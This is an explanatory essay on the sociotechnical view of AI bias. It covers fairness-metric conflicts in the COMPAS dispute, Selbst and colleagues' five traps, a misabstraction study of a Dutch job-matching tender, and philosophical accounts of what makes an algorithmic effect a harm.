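# The sociotechnical view of AI bias: how harm is understood and measured

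## What "bias" and "sociotechnical" mean

AI bias, or algorithmic bias, is the tendency of a computer system to treat, serve or portray some groups of people worse than others. Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science applies the term to every stage of a system's life, from framing the problem to using the finished product, but notes that researchers mostly study bias in the model itself. They run a model on test cases and report a number that compares the results across groups. The sociotechnical view holds that this number is not enough, because harm arises from the model together with the people who use it, the institutions that act on its results and the history behind its data. On this view, measuring bias also requires some theory of society and knowledge from the people it affects.

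### Statistical bias and social bias

To a statistician, bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, with no moral judgement implied. One example comes from a dataset often used in fairness research. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica gathered the criminal records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to see how many were arrested again within two years. The records ran only to the end of March 2016, so two full years of follow-up existed only for people who had entered the data by 1 April 2014. ProPublica kept later entrants who had reoffended but dropped those who had not. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the file contained 998 too many reoffenders, and calculated a two-year reoffending rate of 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in ProPublica's data. The mistake biased ProPublica's estimate upwards.

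Social bias is system behaviour that treats or portrays social groups in a way judged unfair or harmful. Amazon's recruitment algorithm, which penalised women, is a standard case. Identifying social bias requires someone's judgement, and a model can be socially biased without being statistically biased. Suppose a firm has favoured men for decades and a model predicts, correctly on average, whom its managers will hire next. The model's predictions have no statistical bias, but a woman it ranks low because of her sex still has grounds for complaint, and making the model more accurate would not remove them.

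### How fairness metrics come to conflict

Computer scientists usually turn the judgement about groups into a fairness metric, a formula that compares a model's results across groups. For example, suppose a tool that flags people as likely to reoffend is used on two groups of 100 people each. In group A, 50 people go on to reoffend, and in group B, 20 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
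| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| All flags | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |

The tool treats the groups alike by two measures. It flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and the same share of flagged people in each group reoffend, which statisticians call predictive parity. But non-reoffenders in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The tool therefore fails error rate balance, which requires equal rates of false positives (wrong flags among non-reoffenders) and of false negatives (missed reoffenders). It also fails statistical parity, which requires the tool to flag the same proportion of each group.

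Nobody designed the tool to be harder on group A. The gap follows from an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out for any tool of this kind:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends; PPV is the share of flags that are right; and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group A the three factors are 1, 0.25 and 0.8, which gives a false positive rate of 20%. For group B they are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.8, which gives 5%. The groups differ only in the first factor, which depends only on the base rate.

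A designer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a different gap between the groups. If the tool still caught 16 reoffenders in group B but wrongly flagged 16 of the 80 people there who did not reoffend, group B's false positive rate would rise to 20%, the same as group A's. Half of the flags in group B would then be wrong, compared with a fifth in group A, so a judge would have good reason to take a flag less seriously for someone from group B.

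### The COMPAS dispute

The same argument broke out in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial risk score from the company Northpointe that some American courts use. COMPAS rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants with whether they reoffended over the following two years, counting any score above 4 as a prediction of higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black people scored above 4, against 23% of white people. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white people had a low score, against 28% of black people. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

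Northpointe answered that the score was equally predictive for both races. The reporters' own tables roughly support this, since 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with higher scores reoffended. In its reply to the company, ProPublica gave the figure as about 60% for both. The two sides agreed on most of the arithmetic, but each had picked the metric that supported its case. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates, wherever the cut-off is set.

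ProPublica made an error in assembling its data, but the disparity it reported remains after the error is corrected. The error raised the reoffending rate and, with it, the share of flagged people who did reoffend. It did not affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) had already given a more general proof, which concerns three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that among people given a 30% risk, about 30% should reoffend in each group. The second is that people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that the same should be true of people who don't reoffend. All three can hold together only if the tool predicts perfectly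 or the groups have equal base rates, and they can hold approximately only if one of those cases approximately holds. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

There may be a way round the theorem, because its proofs treat base rates as fixed, whereas people sometimes change what they do in response to a penalty. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) describes a two-stage scheme. An institution first equalises the tool's error rates, partly by randomising some decisions, and then adjusts fines or benefits until both groups offend at the same rate. Predictive parity and error rate balance then hold at once. But the same decision may carry a heavier fine for a member of one group than for a member of the other. Penn and Patty point out that income-scaled fines already work on a similar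 principle. The model does not settle whether a court could defend such a scheme when the groups are races.

Adding more metrics does not settle it either. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found incompatible definitions of fairness by the 1970s, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. The paper represents the difference between two groups' data as an arrow in a space of very many dimensions, and each criterion as one direction. A model satisfies a criterion when the arrow has no extent in that direction. A finite list covers only some directions, and the arrow can lie entirely in the others, so a model can satisfy every criterion on the list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. A well-chosen list does shrink the largest gap that can remain. The result is also less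 damning than it sounds, because the proof counts every difference between the groups' data as a possible unfairness, including differences nobody would object to, so someone still has to say which differences matter and why.

The mathematics also leaves open where the base rates come from. In the COMPAS studies, "reoffending" means a new arrest or charge on the record. This is a proxy, an observable quantity used in place of the thing of interest. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will have a higher base rate even if their conduct is the same. The theorems hold whatever the source of the difference, but someone who thinks injustice produced it will not accept it as a neutral starting point.

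### From unequal numbers to harm

Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and her analysis shows one reason why. She considers a simple policy under which a high-risk label brings a longer sentence. Non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate then serve more time on average than those in the other group. The difference equals the gap between the long and short sentences multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. In the worked case, if a flag adds ten months, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average a month and a half more than their counterparts in group B. However, some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of prison, and there a high score is closer to a benefit. The harm caused by the error rates in the table therefore depends on what the institution does with the flag.

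Researchers divide these harms into two kinds. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans, jobs or, in the case of COMPAS, liberty. A representational harm occurs when a system stereotypes, demeans or fails to recognise a social group, as when Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas". Nobody lost a loan or a job as a result, so a metric that compares how loans or jobs are distributed would not have detected the harm. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew the distinction in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem with Bias*, and Crawford presented it to a much larger audience of machine-learning researchers that December in a keynote lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*. They criticised the field for concentrating on allocative harms, which are immediate and fairly easy to count, and neglecting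 representational harms, which are slow, diffuse and hard to formalise.

Later writers added quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. The best-known evidence comes from 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial facial analysis products and found that performance varied with the gender and skin tone of the person pictured. These kinds of harm can overlap. For example, poor quality of service led to a loss of freedom when police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software misidentified him.

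### Three sources of bias

An engineer can know what people lose without knowing where the bias started. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum named three sources of bias, and their answer is still the usual starting point.

Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, and exists before anyone builds the system. The firm that favours men passes this bias on through its hiring records. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. For example, a program that accepts applicants in alphabetical order of surname until the places run out would disadvantage people called Young, even though no one is prejudiced against them. Emergent bias arises when a system is used with people or for purposes that its designers did not have in mind, or when the society around it changes.

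Machine learning can produce emergent bias in a way that hardly existed in 1996. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) points out that many systems update themselves using users' clicks and likes, which can amplify any initial bias. A test before release may catch a skewed dataset, but it cannot catch emergent bias because that does not exist until people are using the system. The case for studying more than the model is therefore strongest for this third source.

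### From coal mines to science and technology studies

The term for that larger object of study, "sociotechnical system", came from research on British coal mining. In 1949 Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was a trainee at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on human relations. His colleague Eric Trist recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that Bamforth went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found an unusual way of working in a seam called the Haighmoor. Elsewhere, mechanisation had split the work into single tasks, each done by one man, and supervisors had become coercive. The Haighmoor miners had equipment at least as advanced, but they worked in small groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Absenteeism was low and output was high. Trist and Bamforth published the institute's first mining study, *Some social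 and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, in 1951, and Trist proposed that researchers treat a workplace as a "socio-technical system", in which results depend on how well the people and equipment fit together.

*Alternative Work Organizations*, a later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, compared two coal faces in the same seam that used the same cutting technology. On one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each paid for its own task. On the other, 41 men worked as a single team, rotated jobs and split their pay equally. The separate groups missed 20% of their shifts and the single team 8.2%. Adjusted for poorer haulage at the first face, output was 78% of potential there and 95% at the second. These differences are large, but they come from only one face of each kind, and the researchers claimed to have established only the direction of the effect, not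 its size.

*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, Chen and Metcalf's briefing for the research institute Data & Society, later retells the story as one about a mine owner who could not make new machinery profitable and called in the Tavistock researchers, who diagnosed the problem. Trist's version deserves more weight because he was there. In his account, the miners proposed the working arrangements, with their union's support and a manager's technical plan, and the researchers came afterwards to learn from them. The difference matters for AI bias because much of the dispute is about whether the people who live with a system know things about it that experts do not.

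Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), the social science of how people make, understand and use technologies, later took up the word, generally without the hyphen, and changed its meaning. The Tavistock group had pictured a social system and a technical system that a good design would match to each other. STS scholars doubt that anyone can separate the two. Wiebe Bijker asked why some early bicycle designs survived and others disappeared, and found much of the answer in disputes over who should ride, including whether women should. Sheila Jasanoff coined "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the visions of a good technological future that nations form and build policy around.

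In AI policy the term has become looser still. Chen and Metcalf find official documents that never define it, and they suspect some technologists of using it to dismiss problems they consider too messy for engineers. They argue that it names an empirical method, which explains how a technology performs by studying the machine and its setting together, and that this method complements technical analysis without replacing it. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and colleagues listed five "traps" that designers of fair systems can fall into when they ignore the setting. For COMPAS, the setting includes the police who make the arrests, the judges who read the scores, and the statutes that determine the possible consequences of a high score for a defendant.

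## Theory from science and technology studies: fairness as a property of whole systems

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice and employment. Because a model is only one component of such a system, they consider it a category error to call the model itself fair, since the word doesn't apply to that kind of thing. On this view, both sides in the COMPAS dispute were mistaken to treat fairness as a property of the scores.

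They trace the error to abstraction, which computer science students learn about on their first day. Abstraction means leaving out detail to handle a problem in a simpler form. It lets a programmer describe a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else. Researchers on fair machine learning treated fairness the same way, as a property of the component, like its accuracy. The five had worked in the field themselves and thought most of its papers were excellent on their own terms, but they objected to its general method.

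People can sometimes judge fairness without examining the whole system. They call an exam or a coin toss fair without inspecting the institution around it, and a recruitment model that marks women down is objectionable in any firm. Still, no fact about a model alone determines how an institution treats people. This claim is weaker than saying that only whole systems can be fair, but it is all Selbst and colleagues need for their five traps. They answer each trap with ideas from science and technology studies, and each answer changes what a fairness metric would have to measure.

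### The framing trap

Designers fall into the framing trap when they model only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. Selbst and colleagues describe three frames, each wider than the last. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks how well a model's outputs match the labels in the data, which is not enough to define fairness. In the data frame, the researcher also examines the inputs and labels, including people's race or sex, and can calculate the usual fairness metrics. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output. For example, a pretrial risk tool estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

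A tool can flag two groups at the same rate while the court using it detains them at different rates. Suppose a tool flags 300 of the 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, X and Y. The judge detains everyone flagged, plus 10% of the unflagged people in group X and 2% of those in group Y.

| Invented figures | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the tool, all detained | 300 | 300 |
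| Unflagged | 700 | 700 |
| Unflagged but detained by the judge | 70 (10%) | 14 (2%) |
| All detained | 370 (37.0%) | 314 (31.4%) |

The tool satisfies statistical parity exactly, yet the court detains 56 more people from group X. If the tool flags a share f of a group, and the judge detains a share a of the flagged people and a share b of the rest, then the share in detention is

fa + (1 − f)b

The tool's designer controls only f. Here f and a are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from b, and equals 0.7 × (0.10 − 0.02), or 5.6 percentage points. If the judge's habits stayed the same, the designer could equalise detentions by flagging about 238 people in group X instead of 300, but the tool would then fail the parity test. A tool can therefore pass the parity test while the court still detains the two groups at different rates. This gap does not prove that the judge is prejudiced,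 because she may know something about the 70 people that is missing from the tool's data. Selbst and colleagues cite research in which judges did not follow such recommendations consistently.

Their remedy is "heterogeneous engineering", a term from the sociologist John Law. His *Technology and Heterogeneous Engineering* explains it through Portuguese seafaring. In 1291 the Vivaldi brothers of Genoa took two galleys into the Atlantic, bound for the Indies, and vanished. A galley needed 150 to 200 men to move it and could not carry enough food and water to go far from land. Cape Bojador, on the Saharan coast, had no supplies, and the wind and current there made it very hard to return. The Portuguese eventually got past it with a sailing ship that needed no rowers, a magnetic compass, and a route home that led far out to sea before turning towards Lisbon. The ship, the compass and the route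 worked only together. Law concludes that an analyst should describe people, equipment and natural forces in the same terms, "rather than adding the social as an explanatory afterthought".

For the pretrial tool, this means including the judge in the model, along with the rules and incentives she works under. A metric would then compare detentions rather than the tool's flags.

### The portability trap

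The portability trap is moving a classification tool to a setting where its assumptions fail. Programmers admire code that works anywhere, and the same classification method can predict who will default on a loan, reoffend or do badly in a job. One well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" that fits around any classifier. But a tool's assumptions can fail even between neighbouring court districts, which may have different concerns about fairness. Machine learning has methods for adapting a model to a new setting, but they represent the setting only as a change in the statistical relationship between inputs and labels. The data that go into the model could be identical in two counties even if one responds to a high risk of missing court by jailing the defendant and the other by providing a free bus ticket.

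Selbst and colleagues draw their remedy from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had designed for different electrical fittings and had not considered how villagers would share a generator, or how anyone would meter the electricity and pay for it. Akrich called such built-in expectations about users a "script", which works only where the people and things it relies on are in place. In *Como descrever os objetos técnicos?*, the Portuguese version of an essay on describing technical objects, Akrich adds that these objects have political content because they give roles to some actors and exclude others. A risk score, for instance, gives roles to the judge who reads it and the defendant who supplies the data, but may give none to the defence lawyer.

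In practice, developers would publish their code's intended uses and limits rather than label the code itself "fair". A fairness result from one court would also be weak evidence of fairness in another, so someone would need to measure again there.

### The formalism trap

A designer who treats a formula as the whole meaning of fairness falls into the formalism trap. Fairness metrics conflict, so someone has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics. The consequences of errors in a particular setting can help with that choice. When an employer screens CVs, letting a weak candidate through leads to one extra interview, but wrongly rejecting a good one ends that person's chances. In a criminal court, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

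Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any formula for fairness could be adequate, for three reasons. First, fairness is partly a matter of procedure. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. American regulators have a rule of thumb that if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another, the gap is evidence of discrimination. Computer scientists turned this rule into a metric, but in law the gap does not settle the case. The employer may answer that its selection test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the complainant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative. Second, fairness depends on context, because people draw distinctions all the time and only knowledge of a culture reveals which ones are wrongful. Third,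 fairness is open to dispute, and a formula in code does not adapt when campaigns, elections and lawsuits change what a society counts as discrimination.

The remedy here comes from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who developed the theory behind Bijker's work on bicycles. When a technology is new, different "relevant social groups" want it to solve different problems, and so favour different versions. Pinch and Bijker call the end of this debate closure. It may come because a group's problem has gone away, because a powerful company prefers one version, or because someone has redefined the problem to fit an existing solution. Selbst and colleagues suspect that fair machine learning is heading for closure by redefinition. If everyone in the field agrees that fairness is a mathematical property, a system with the right formula counts as fair, whatever happens when a court uses it. Researchers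 and companies have a say in that agreement, but the people being judged usually have very little.

This remedy requires a record of whose idea of fairness a metric expresses and who disagreed, rather than a better formula, so that people can reopen the question later. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, accepts that formal definitions let auditors verify a system, but still objects that these definitions detach fairness from the conditions in which people use the system.

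Selbst and colleagues borrow from both Law and Pinch and Bijker, but the two approaches are not fully compatible. Law criticises the social constructivists, among whom he counts Pinch and Bijker, for treating social interests as the force behind every technology. Sometimes a physical force such as the wind is harder to change than a social group such as merchants. Similarly, interest groups can influence which fairness metric a court adopts, but they cannot change Chouldechova's identity, which ties error rates to base rates.

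### The ripple effect trap

The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence on their work, and their reaction may change over time. The tool can also change what the institution values. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes of punishment in legal theory, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution. A risk score used in sentencing measures dangerousness, which bears mainly on one purpose, keeping offenders where they cannot commit further crimes. Judges may come to give that purpose more weight simply because there is a score for it.

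The social effects of a new technology are hard to predict in detail, but STS scholars have found some common patterns. The computer scientist Rob Kling used the term "reinforcement politics" for the way existing groups use a new technology to strengthen their position. For instance, when two otherwise identical hospitals acquired CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who would run them and interpret the results.

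Another pattern is reactivity, in which people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. Borrowers learn to game their credit scores, and academics learn to game their publication counts. The COMPAS questionnaire asks how many of a defendant's friends have been arrested, and most defendants could guess which answer would count against them. If the designers assumed honest answers, lying would distort the scores. The distortion could also differ between groups, for example if one group had better legal advice.

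Politics can also change a tool's purpose. A county might adopt a risk score to reduce its jail population, then elect a government that uses the same score to keep people in jail.

A test before launch is therefore not enough to measure fairness. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies that monitor how the tool affects its setting. In the invented example, a designer who cut the flags in group X to 238 to offset the judge's habits would have to check again, because the judge might respond to fewer flags by detaining more people on her own initiative.

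### Whether to build at all

The remaining trap, solutionism, is failing to recognize that the best solution may not involve technology. Even a careful designer who starts with a model and keeps adding context will never consider having no model. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest working through the traps in reverse order, so that designers first ask whether to build a system at all.

A county that wants to detain fewer people before trial could buy a risk tool, but it could also routinely release people charged with non-violent crimes, which would make most risk scores unnecessary. Selbst and colleagues say researchers should compare the tool with policies like this one as well as with other algorithms. They think modelling is likely to fail, however much context the designer adds, when people still disagree about what fairness requires or keep changing their minds. They expect the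 same when a model would need information that nobody can collect, such as how local politics will change, and they would strongly resist introducing a tool that needed such information. Where the evidence is merely incomplete, they advise studying what might happen before introducing a tool, especially if the stakes are high.

However, choosing not to build a tool leaves judges deciding as they did before, and their decisions may be just as biased and harder to examine. Selbst and colleagues allow for this by including the existing human process in the comparison. They also accept that designers do not always have a choice. Pennsylvania law, for example, required a risk assessment for sentencing, which left only the other four traps to consider.

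### If all context matters, can anything be modelled?

An engineer may object that this would make it impossible to build anything, because a judge's decisions may depend on jail space, the next election, police patrols and the bus timetable, and no model could include them all. Law himself says that large-scale heterogeneous engineering is difficult because the parts are hard to keep in place.

Selbst and colleagues agree that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask designers to draw the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, and to state which parts of the system a fairness guarantee covers. In the invented example, a designer who included the judge might guarantee that detention rates will differ by no more than two percentage points, provided that judges depart from the tool's advice as often as they did in the pilot. The designer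 would also state that the guarantee does not cover how police choose whom to arrest.

This makes the work possible, but it leaves open which social element the designer should include. A designer could model the judge, satisfy the rule and miss a bias that lies entirely in the arrests. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) found something like this in three branches of AI research, including fair machine learning, where researchers often avoid the traps skilfully, but by deferring some of the risks.

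In *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, Bijker and Law (1992) describe a model as "a kind of statement of priorities", a bet that for certain purposes some things matter more than others. What belongs in the model then depends on the question. Their example is the Cypress Structure, a raised section of motorway in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the 1989 earthquake. Its concrete pillars had vertical steel rods but no spiral ones. Engineers knew this and worried about it, but the authorities had postponed repairs for lack of money, which resulted from political decisions about taxes and priorities. A model of the pillars was enough to work out whether the road would fall, but explaining why it had stayed dangerous meant including the politics as well. Similarly, a study of an AI model's outputs can show whether it makes more errors for one group, but a study of what those errors do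 to people has to include the people who act on those outputs.

### Misabstraction

de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, take the argument further by giving up the suspicion of abstraction itself. Every large organisation depends on it. In an employment service, the data scientist and the caseworker know different things, and each needs a simplified account of the other's work. The fault is to leave out something critical, so that the simplified version causes trouble when it returns to the real setting. They call this a misabstraction. For example, a decision tool that comes between caseworkers and jobseekers may displace the conversations in which caseworkers learned about people's circumstances.

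De Troya and colleagues look for such faults by dividing the setting into four frames. They tested the method on a tender from the UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for a system that would profile jobseekers and match them with vacancies using a standard list of skills. They analysed the six of the tender's 17 documents that dealt with system requirements and found something missing in every frame.

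| Frame | What it covers | What the tender lacked | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Data, model, performance measures | Any standard for the quality of matches, overall or by group | The system works worse for some groups and nobody finds out |
| Operational | Caseworkers and their use of the tool | A clear way for caseworkers to see why the system proposed a match | Caseworkers cannot recognise or report a discriminatory pattern |
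| Organisational | Management, contracts, training, complaints | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | Poor recommendations go uncorrected |
| Institutional | Laws and social norms | Any reference to anti-discrimination law | The supplier prepares no response to discrimination |

For each gap, the researchers name the frame, the missing factor, the mismatch it creates between designer and user, the resulting weakness in the system, and the consequence. In the algorithmic frame, the missing factor is quality assurance. In its tender, the UWV promised that standardised data would improve the results but set no measure of improvement, so suppliers would not know what quality it expected. A supplier could meet every requirement and still deliver a system that gave bad advice to particular groups, who would then lose opportunities.

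A gap in one frame can also cause harm in another. The tender does not mention anti-discrimination law (an institutional gap), so nothing requires the supplier to audit the model for bias (an algorithmic gap). The person harmed is a jobseeker in a caseworker's office who never hears about a suitable job.

This is an analysis of a tender document for a system that nobody had yet built, so the harms are possibilities. The UWV may already have a complaints department, and it has to obey anti-discrimination law whether or not a tender mentions it. The strongest evidence is that the same tender covers security and privacy in detail, citing specific articles of European data protection law. Its writers evidently knew how to turn a legal duty into a requirement, but they did not do so for discrimination.

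The method also depends heavily on judging which omissions are "critical", because the four frames only show where to look. To make that judgment, de Troya and colleagues rely on harms that other researchers have documented in hiring systems, and they admit that the method will not reveal every relevant factor. It is therefore most useful where there is already good evidence about what goes wrong.

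### The case for formal methods

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), a group of economists, computer scientists and lawyers, accept much of this diagnosis and draw a more hopeful conclusion. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, they agree that algorithms take in bias from the people who build them, but argue that discrimination is easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why he preferred one candidate, and no one can make him decide again with only the applicant's sex changed. An investigator can run that test on an algorithm as often as necessary.

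Kleinberg and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two algorithms. The "screener" scores each applicant, and the "trainer" builds the screener from past data. The trainer's behaviour follows from human choices that an investigator can examine. Its builders choose which outcome to predict. For instance, a police force that trains its screener on the number of arrests will hire different people from one that trains it on rapport with the community. The builders also choose what information to collect about applicants, which past cases to use, and how to train on them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that an investigator can divide the discrimination in a screening process into contributions from these choices. Any remaining gap between groups reflects disadvantages that arose outside the process, such as worse schools.

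They also argue that banning algorithms from using race can backfire. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for black students, only an algorithm with access to race can detect that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe, 2021), a review of 310 articles, also notes that laws against collecting such data conflict with algorithms that need the data to prevent discrimination. It concludes that a purely social approach can be as inadequate as a purely technical one.

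The invented court shows how the two sides of the debate can help each other, because the formal tool helps to expose the problem that the framing trap describes. Without the tool, the court's files would show only that the judge detained 370 people from one group and 314 from the other. With the tool's flags on record, an investigator can see that the entire gap comes from people whom the judge detained against the tool's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that proper records would reveal every such override.

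All this depends on record-keeping. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require firms to store their training data and algorithms and open them to examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The abstract of a later paper, listed under Sunstein (2020), concedes that algorithms "as applied today" can increase the risk of discrimination.

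An algorithm also cannot learn some things from the records. If a firm is hostile to women and their work suffers, an algorithm may correctly predict that the next woman it hires will do less well, but it cannot predict what would happen if the firm changed. If women never apply, the algorithm has no data on them. In the article's most striking result, Kleinberg and colleagues report that an algorithm that ranked New York defendants by risk could in principle let the city jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Even this benefit depends on the social system around the algorithm, because the city would get it only if judges followed the ranking.

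Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, reply more directly to the critics, including Selbst and colleagues. They argue that computing cannot solve injustice by itself but can support wider reform in four ways. One is by diagnosing problems, as when Buolamwini and Gebru measured the error rates of facial analysis products, after which Microsoft and IBM reported improvements. The danger is that a measure can become a target, as with employers who take care to satisfy the 80% rule while neglecting other forms of discrimination.

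Computing can also force people to state their goals precisely, which Abebe and colleagues call its role as a formaliser. In an invented example, a city can afford one subsidy, which would cut either one family's risk of eviction from 90% to 80% or another's from 30% to 5%. The city should help the second family if it wants the fewest evictions, but the first if it wants to protect whoever is worst off. Abebe and colleagues cite a study of financial shocks in which two such goals sometimes ranked households in exactly opposite orders. Writing a program to allocate the subsidy would force the city to choose between the goals, a choice that an official's promise to "help those in need" leaves open.

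Selbst and colleagues fear that code locks in one contested idea of fairness, but Abebe and colleagues reply that a vague standard also contains a choice, which is harder to see and challenge. Either can be right, depending on the case. A formula gives residents something definite to oppose if a county publishes and debates it, but not if a company keeps it secret. Abebe and colleagues accept that formalising a decision does not guarantee that anyone will make it openly.

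Another of the four roles is to use a new technology to draw attention to an old problem. Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* is about American poverty policy, but more people probably read it because it described algorithms. The risk is that people blame the software and forget the policy.

Another of the four roles is rebuttal, in which computer scientists show what technology cannot do, as in the proofs that fairness metrics conflict. Experts also told American immigration authorities that no algorithm could reliably identify visa applicants who would become "positively contributing" members of society, and the authorities later dropped their plan for one. But proof that a tool works badly can prompt someone to build a better one. Nabil Hassein argued in 2017 that making facial recognition equally accurate for all races is a different aim from restricting its use by the police,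 because even a perfectly accurate system could make oppressive policing worse. Several American cities have since banned their police from using facial recognition.

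## Ethical theory: what makes an effect on people a harm

Science and technology studies can show that a court or an employer treats two groups differently, but not which of those differences are harms. Moral philosophers usually start from the comparative idea that an event harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. In *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) find that most writing on algorithmic harm never defines "harm", and that the exceptions typically rely on a comparative account from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg.

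The comparison works well in simple cases. If a mistaken risk score keeps a woman in jail for a month when she would otherwise have gone home, the score harms her, and the size of the harm is the difference between her month in jail and the month she would have had at home. Auditors also know what to look for: people's situations with the system and without it. Problems arise when those situations are the same.

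### A penalty that changes nobody's result

Suppose a haulage firm uses an AI hiring assistant to score applicants' recorded answers. The assistant scores speakers of a stigmatised dialect eight points lower than speakers of the standard language for the same content. Experiments have found this kind of bias in real language models. The firm has enough vacancies for everyone it considers suitable. Of the 100 dialect speakers who apply, 80 lack the lorry licence that the job requires. Eight of the other 20 score well enough to get a job despite the penalty, and 12 fall below the cut-off. If those 12 had passed, their files would have gone to a recruiter who dislikes the dialect and would have rejected them all.

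| What the firm corrects (invented figures) | Dialect speakers who get a job |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| Only the assistant's penalty | 8 |
| Only the recruiter's prejudice | 8 |
| Both | 20 |

The assistant's penalty made no difference to who got a job, so on the comparative account it harmed none of the 100. That is reasonable for the 80 people without a licence, but much harder to accept for the 12 qualified applicants who missed out on a job because of how they speak. The recruiter could make the same excuse as the assistant's supplier, since correcting her prejudice alone would not have helped those 12 either.

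A metric based on this account would compare people's outcomes with and without the penalty, and here it would show zero difference. A test that compared only the scores would show an eight-point difference. The firm can still learn from the first result that repairing the software will get nobody a job unless the recruiter changes as well.

### Compared with what?

"Without the assistant" can mean several things. If the firm would have left everything to the recruiter, the 12 are no worse off. If she would have hired only five dialect speakers, the group is better off with the assistant, despite the penalty. All 92 unsuccessful applicants are no worse off than before they applied, but by that standard no rejection could harm anyone. Compared with a hiring process free of prejudice, each of the 12 has lost a job.

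The unprejudiced baseline gives the answer most people would want, but only by assuming what the account was supposed to explain, because an auditor who compares the actual result with a fair one has already decided what fairness requires. Johansson and Risberg note in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that comparative accounts of harm need a baseline and that the known attempts to specify one run into problems.

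Adam Wingårdh (2026) argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that the victim would not have been. If the assistant had never scored a particular applicant, the firm might have used the recruiter, a rival product or a shorter form, and there may be no fact about which it would have used. An auditor can avoid this problem by specifying the comparison, for example by running the same answer through the assistant in the standard language. But this measures how the assistant responds to dialect, not whether the applicant would have been better off.

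### When either prejudice was enough

Petersson (2018) gives a close parallel to the case of the 12 qualified applicants in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*. A journal rejects any paper that either of its two reviewers turns down, and both turn his down. He would have been better off if the paper had been accepted, but neither reviewer's decision alone changed the outcome, so on the simple comparison neither harmed him.

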